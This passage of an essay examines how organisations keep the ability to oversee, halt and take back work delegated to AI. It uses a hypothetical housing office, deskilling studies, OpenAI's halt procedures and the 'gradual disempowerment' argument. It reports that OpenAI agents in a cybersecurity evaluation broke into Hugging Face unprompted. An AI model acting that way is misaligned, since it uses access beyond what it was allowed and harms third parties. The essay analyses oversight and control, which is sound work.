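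In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

Dividing fault this way takes account of the control that both the driver and the manufacturer had, which the criminal case in Tempe did not. But it can leave a company with too little reason to prevent accidents. Suppose Tesla could have prevented this crash with a change costing $60 million. The change would be worth making to avoid $129 million of harm, but Tesla would save only $42.6 million by making it. McGee couldn't have made the change, however large his share of the fault. Punitive damages can correct this weak incentive, but juries award them only for serious misconduct.

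California's suit against OpenAI will test how courts treat harm that AI agents cause without being instructed to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on November 16. According to a Los Angeles Times report that month, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that OpenAI endangered the public. No court has ruled on these allegations. To establish that the attack was foreseeable, the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted this particular attack, only that the company should have expected something like it. The coin-toss view of responsibility in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's work is similar. It holds that someone who knowingly leaves a matter to chance has to answer for the result.

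### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Laws that require human review may create moral crumple zones. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws and other policy documents from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on each decision, which is narrower than the usual sense. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and many experiments on reviewers support him. The policies then make flawed systems look safe enough to use.

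One of his examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises all the worries about accuracy and fairness that the court had hoped to avoid.

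Review can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. But he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department's leaders had decided to use it.

Green would make a public agency justify a system before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to explain why the decision suits an algorithm, publish evidence that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and show in experiments that people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. Green would also ban some uses no matter how accurate the system was.

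The main objection to requiring approval is that delay also harms people. In the Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a clinic that screens 50,000 women a year would find about 70 fewer cancers at screening if approval took a year, although some of those might never have caused harm. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses and points out that agencies can improve their decisions in other ways while they wait. But a good system would also help most with high-stakes decisions, so an approval process should take into account the errors people already make.

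Elected bodies can also approve bad systems. An elected government ran the Robodebt scheme, and voters may care little about a programme that harms a small or unpopular group. Approval can go out of date when a supplier changes its software. Green would require agencies to keep monitoring how people use the system, but monitoring helps only if somebody can withdraw approval.

Another objection is that human review may improve. Green accepts that it can, for example if people make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's answer. He replies that even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a system with an unjust purpose. That is true, but most housing software has an acceptable purpose and may need only better review.

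The most useful part of Green's proposal is that the organisation must prove its safeguards work before it relies on them. The housing office could publish its mandate, its error rates for different groups of tenants and the share of planted errors its reviewers caught, then ask the council to vote. If a reviewer later missed a hidden emergency, everyone could see whether the office had given reviewers a task people can do. Green would still hold reviewers responsible, but only for what the organisation could reasonably expect of them.

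### Names beside the tasks

The office should settle these responsibilities before the system starts. Each role needs a named person and a deputy, because a specific person has to answer a tenant's letter. The software company's duties have to be in the contract, because the office can't give orders to the company's engineers. Whoever can stop the system shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the money it saves.

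| Task | Who answers for it | Authority they need | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Director of housing, with the council's approval | Set priorities among tenants, and change them | A system that does what the office asked but serves tenants badly |
| Building | Safety lead at the software company | Delay a release, correct faults and tell customers about every known limit | Defects, and limits the company kept quiet about |
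| Deploying | Head of repairs | Choose which requests the system handles, hire enough reviewers and refuse an update | Using the system on untested cases or with too few staff |
| Reviewing | Duty officer | See the tenant's own words, overrule any date and refuse an unmanageable caseload | Errors that a careful person with enough time would have caught |
| Stopping | Operations manager on call | Suspend all or part of the system at once, without permission or fear of reprisal | Letting it run after a clear warning |

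## Keep the ability to take decisions back

The operations manager can suspend the housing system at any hour, but tenants will still report about 500 faults every working day, and someone has to schedule those repairs. If nobody can do that without the system, the manager has a strong reason never to suspend it.

The right to take decisions back can lose its value while the system is working well. Staff who no longer choose repair dates get slower and worse at it, and some leave. The repair contractor closes its telephone desk because bookings now arrive from software. Even the office's aims can change to fit what the system supplies. Suppose the system schedules every dripping tap for repair six weeks away, and tenants stop reporting dripping taps. Reports fall, average waiting times improve, and after two years the council considers six weeks normal.

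The office also has no authority over the contractor's software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. The office can at least require in its contract that the contractor accept bookings from a person.

### Stopping a system and replacing its work

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company controls its models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that research jobs stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a process also halts if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert about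 it was false.

In 35 seconds, the housing system would choose less than one more date. But few people outside OpenAI are waiting for the output of a research job, so when one is halted, the company mainly loses time and computing. An organisation that halts a system its customers rely on also has to get the work done some other way. A halt mechanism doesn't help with that, and it doesn't undo earlier decisions. If the housing system had been choosing dates badly for ten working days, tenants would already have about 4,750 routine dates from it.

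In the off-switch game, switching the system off has a value of 0. For an office with no fallback, the value is much less than 0, so a manager who is unsure whether the system is failing will tend to leave it on.

Suppose the housing office has kept three of its original ten staff, one more than before because of the telephone line, and for five working days stops using the system that chooses dates.

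| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Arrive in five days (5 × 500) | 2,500 |
| Decided by three staff (3 × 50 × 5) | 750 |
| Still waiting | 1,750 |

About 125 of the 2,500 requests concern safety. Staff can decide all of them in 2.5 of the 15 available staff days, which leaves time for 625 routine requests.

Most tenants with a dripping tap can wait another week. But at the usual rate, about three of the week's 2,375 routine requests are hidden emergencies, and if staff work in order of arrival, two of those will probably be among the 1,750 left waiting. Staff could first spend half a minute checking each routine request for signs of danger. That would take about 2.5 staff days and leave another 125 requests waiting, which seems worthwhile.

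These figures assume that the three staff do nothing else. If the same fault forced the office to withdraw the telephone system too, the staff would also have to answer about 750 calls that week. At ten minutes each, the calls would take 125 hours, and three people working eight-hour days have only 120. The office could then no longer promise to handle every safety request, so it should arrange for another department to take calls.

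A longer withdrawal is much worse, because the queue grows by 350 requests a day. If the office needed 60 working days to hire and train seven people, 21,000 requests would be waiting by the time they started. Klarna was in an easier position, because it kept its AI assistant running while it recruited human agents again.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this rate at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each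 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 60 fewer per 1,000 colonoscopies.

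The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had any AI. In the later months, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI and 25.3% of those done with it. A hospital that looked only at the later months would conclude that the AI had raised detection, even though both rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may also have arisen because the doctors had become worse at working without AI. An organisation therefore needs to measure how well its staff do the work before it hands the work over.

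The study was observational, so it can't establish that the AI caused the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But the centres also performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more people from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The centre with the highest rate at the start, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, perhaps partly because it had started with an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced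 the doctors' skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after losing it. For less experienced doctors the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this was not a clear change once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

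The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a fall in the experienced doctors' detection rate to about 23%. The AI also hadn't improved their detection while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after the AI is gone. That would help in a long withdrawal, but the housing office needs its staff to choose dates well in the first week.

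### Overseers who lose practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. To judge an agent's work, people need to know the task, pay close attention and understand what the agent is doing. They keep up their knowledge of the task by gathering evidence and weighing alternatives themselves, which they do less once an agent does it for them. The agent also produces more steps than they can read, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. As the agent improves, people have fewer reasons to step in, so they get less practice, and newcomers may never learn the task.

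Much of this argument comes from Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial plants, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary is short and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour short, confident summaries, which make it harder for the next overseer to notice a problem.

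The argument combines research on older forms of automation with early studies of AI users and those users' own reports of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility, and they don't present a study that tracked over several years how many errors people overseeing agents caught. An organisation that plants errors every month could collect this evidence itself. If a reviewer's catch rate fell from 60% to 40% over a year while the planted errors stayed equally hard to spot, the organisation would have good reason to change that person's duties.

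Mitchell and colleagues recommend responding to missed errors with a break, a change of tasks or retraining. They also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. They acknowledge that tracking missed errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that many of the fading skills are no longer worth having. For example, few people would want housing staff to practise filling in paper booking cards that nobody will use again.

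For the fallback to work, people need to keep any skill they would need sooner than they could relearn it or hire someone who has it. They also need to keep the skills that help them notice when the system is failing, because otherwise they won't know when to withdraw it. The housing office might reason as follows.

| Skill | When staff would need it | How long to regain it | Keep practising? |
|---|---|---|---|
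| Recognising danger in a tenant's description | The same day, and to check the system | Months | Yes |
| Fitting repairs into the crews' calendars | The same day | Weeks | Yes |
| Writing to tenants | The same day | No time, with a standard letter | No |
| Forecasting next winter's heating repairs | In a few months | Weeks, or hire a consultant | No |

Staff who list the system's tasks may leave some out because the system has done them for so long that nobody remembers them. The office is more likely to find these tasks by switching the system off for a morning.

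### Many harmless delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues from six premises that a society could lose control of its objectives through many delegations that each look harmless.

1. Economies, governments and cultures now produce outcomes that broadly satisfy people, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law willingly.
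3. If AI does more of the work, these institutions will need people less, and people will lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Changes in one institution spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more.
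6. If the institutions all drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to influence events or command resources, and eventually even to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe because it would be global and permanent.

Robodebt illustrates the second premise, which is the least obvious. Before automation, staff had to do each review, which limited the harm a bad rule could do, although nobody had intended this as a safeguard. Staff can also refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it. The housing office has lost seven people who could have done either. That may not matter much in one office, but a government that automated most of its offices would need far fewer people's cooperation to do whatever it wanted.

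All of this can happen even if AI systems obey. Organisations may delegate because their competitors do, and Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that this would concentrate power in a few people's hands rather than take it from everyone. Even if wages disappeared, owners of companies and other assets would receive the income from AI's work, and governments could tax any income that AI systems kept. The few dozen people who lead the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to change course. The essay guesses that, if developers can make AI systems do what people intend, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

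This objection mainly concerns the sixth premise, and it gives little reassurance to people outside the small group that keeps its power. Property and taxes also protect people only while a government enforces the rules, and the third premise gives a reason governments might stop enforcing them for most people's benefit.

Good advisers may not be enough either. In the discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind the argument imagines local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might become so good at making binding threats that no agreement is possible. The researcher is unsure which would happen and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

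The essay also argues that handing over control could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared their aims might achieve those aims better. This is the usual argument for delegating, and it can apply to large decisions as well as small ones. But a delegator could be wrong about whether the system shares their aims, and being able to take decisions back limits the harm from that mistake.

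Another of the essay's objections is that when a problem is gradual, people have time to understand it better before they respond. That only helps if they can still respond by then. A housing office that discovers a serious fault in its third year, when it has three staff, can't respond as it could have in its first month, when it had ten.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises such scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which might start before powerful AI arrives, merely because people expect it. This makes a smooth loss of power less plausible. But workers can win a strike because their employer needs them, so by the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, such opposition would weaken as AI did more of the work.

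Nobody can yet test these predictions about whole societies, but an organisation can test whether it can take back the decisions it has delegated.

### Plan the withdrawal before the handover

The housing office should keep deciding some cases manually. Its three staff already decide a sample of 475 routine requests from scratch each month, about 158 each, which takes roughly three days. This work can serve as practice as well as a check on the system, provided that everyone takes part and nobody sees the system's date first. The office should compare the results with how staff performed before the handover, when each person decided 50 requests a day and got 3% wrong. If each now managed only 35 a day, withdrawing the system for five days would leave 1,975 requests waiting instead of 1,750.

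Three people can't replace the system for long, but the office doesn't have to keep all ten. Suppose the seven who left took jobs in other council departments and each came back one day a month to choose dates. At €200 a day, that would cost €1,400 a month, compared with the €32,300 the office saves each month by dividing the work with the system. If the other departments released all seven while the system was withdrawn, the office could again handle 500 requests a day.

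Those departments may have their own systems and plan to use the same seven people. The council should therefore keep one list of everything it has delegated and who would take over each task. Then it can see which systems it could withdraw at the same time.

Unannounced drills show whether the plan works. Four times a year, the operations manager could suspend the system for half a day without warning. About 250 requests would arrive, and three staff working at their old speed would decide 75 of them, leaving 175 for the system when it resumed. The manager should record how long the first safety request waited and whether the contractor accepted bookings from a person. Staff might find that the only list of next week's visits is inside the suspended system. The manager should call off the drill if it puts tenants at risk, for instance during a hard frost.

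Each delegation should also expire, perhaps after 12 months, unless somebody makes a case for continuing it. The head of repairs should decide three months before the expiry date, to leave time to hire people if the delegation isn't renewed. Renewal can become as automatic as clicking through permission requests, so the decision should be based on the latest drill results and error rates. Someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the system should also have to agree to it.

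Some problems will require withdrawing the delegation before it expires. Before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result, the office should write down what will trigger a withdrawal.

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Staff find 30 or more bad dates in the month's sample of 475 | Takes back the kinds of request with the most errors |
| The system reclassifies a safety request as routine | Suspends it that day |
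| The supplier changes the software without notice | Suspends it until the office has repeated its tests |
| Nobody can explain a serious alert within an hour | Suspends it until somebody can |
| Staff fail a drill | Gives the system fewer kinds of request until they pass |

The limit of 30 allows for chance. If the system still gets 4% of dates wrong, the sample will contain 30 or more bad dates in only about one month in a hundred. If the error rate doubles to 8%, the sample will reach 30 in more than nine months out of ten. A lower limit would detect smaller changes but cause more false alarms, and after several of those, staff may start to ignore the alarms.

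The office should also review the objective itself once a year, because a report that the system has met its targets doesn't show whether they are still the right ones. The director of housing could ask tenants, staff and councillors to rank 20 real requests by urgency without seeing how the system ranked them, then compare their rankings with the system's and with the previous year's.

If the answers have changed, the director needs to find out why. Tenants may care more about damp because they have learned how it affects their children's health, which is a good reason to change the system's instructions. But they may rank dripping taps lower only because they have given up hope of a visit within six weeks. To tell these apart, the office can ask tenants for their reasons and inspect 100 randomly chosen flats for unreported faults. If 30 have dripping taps, the office can't count the drop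 in reports as a success.
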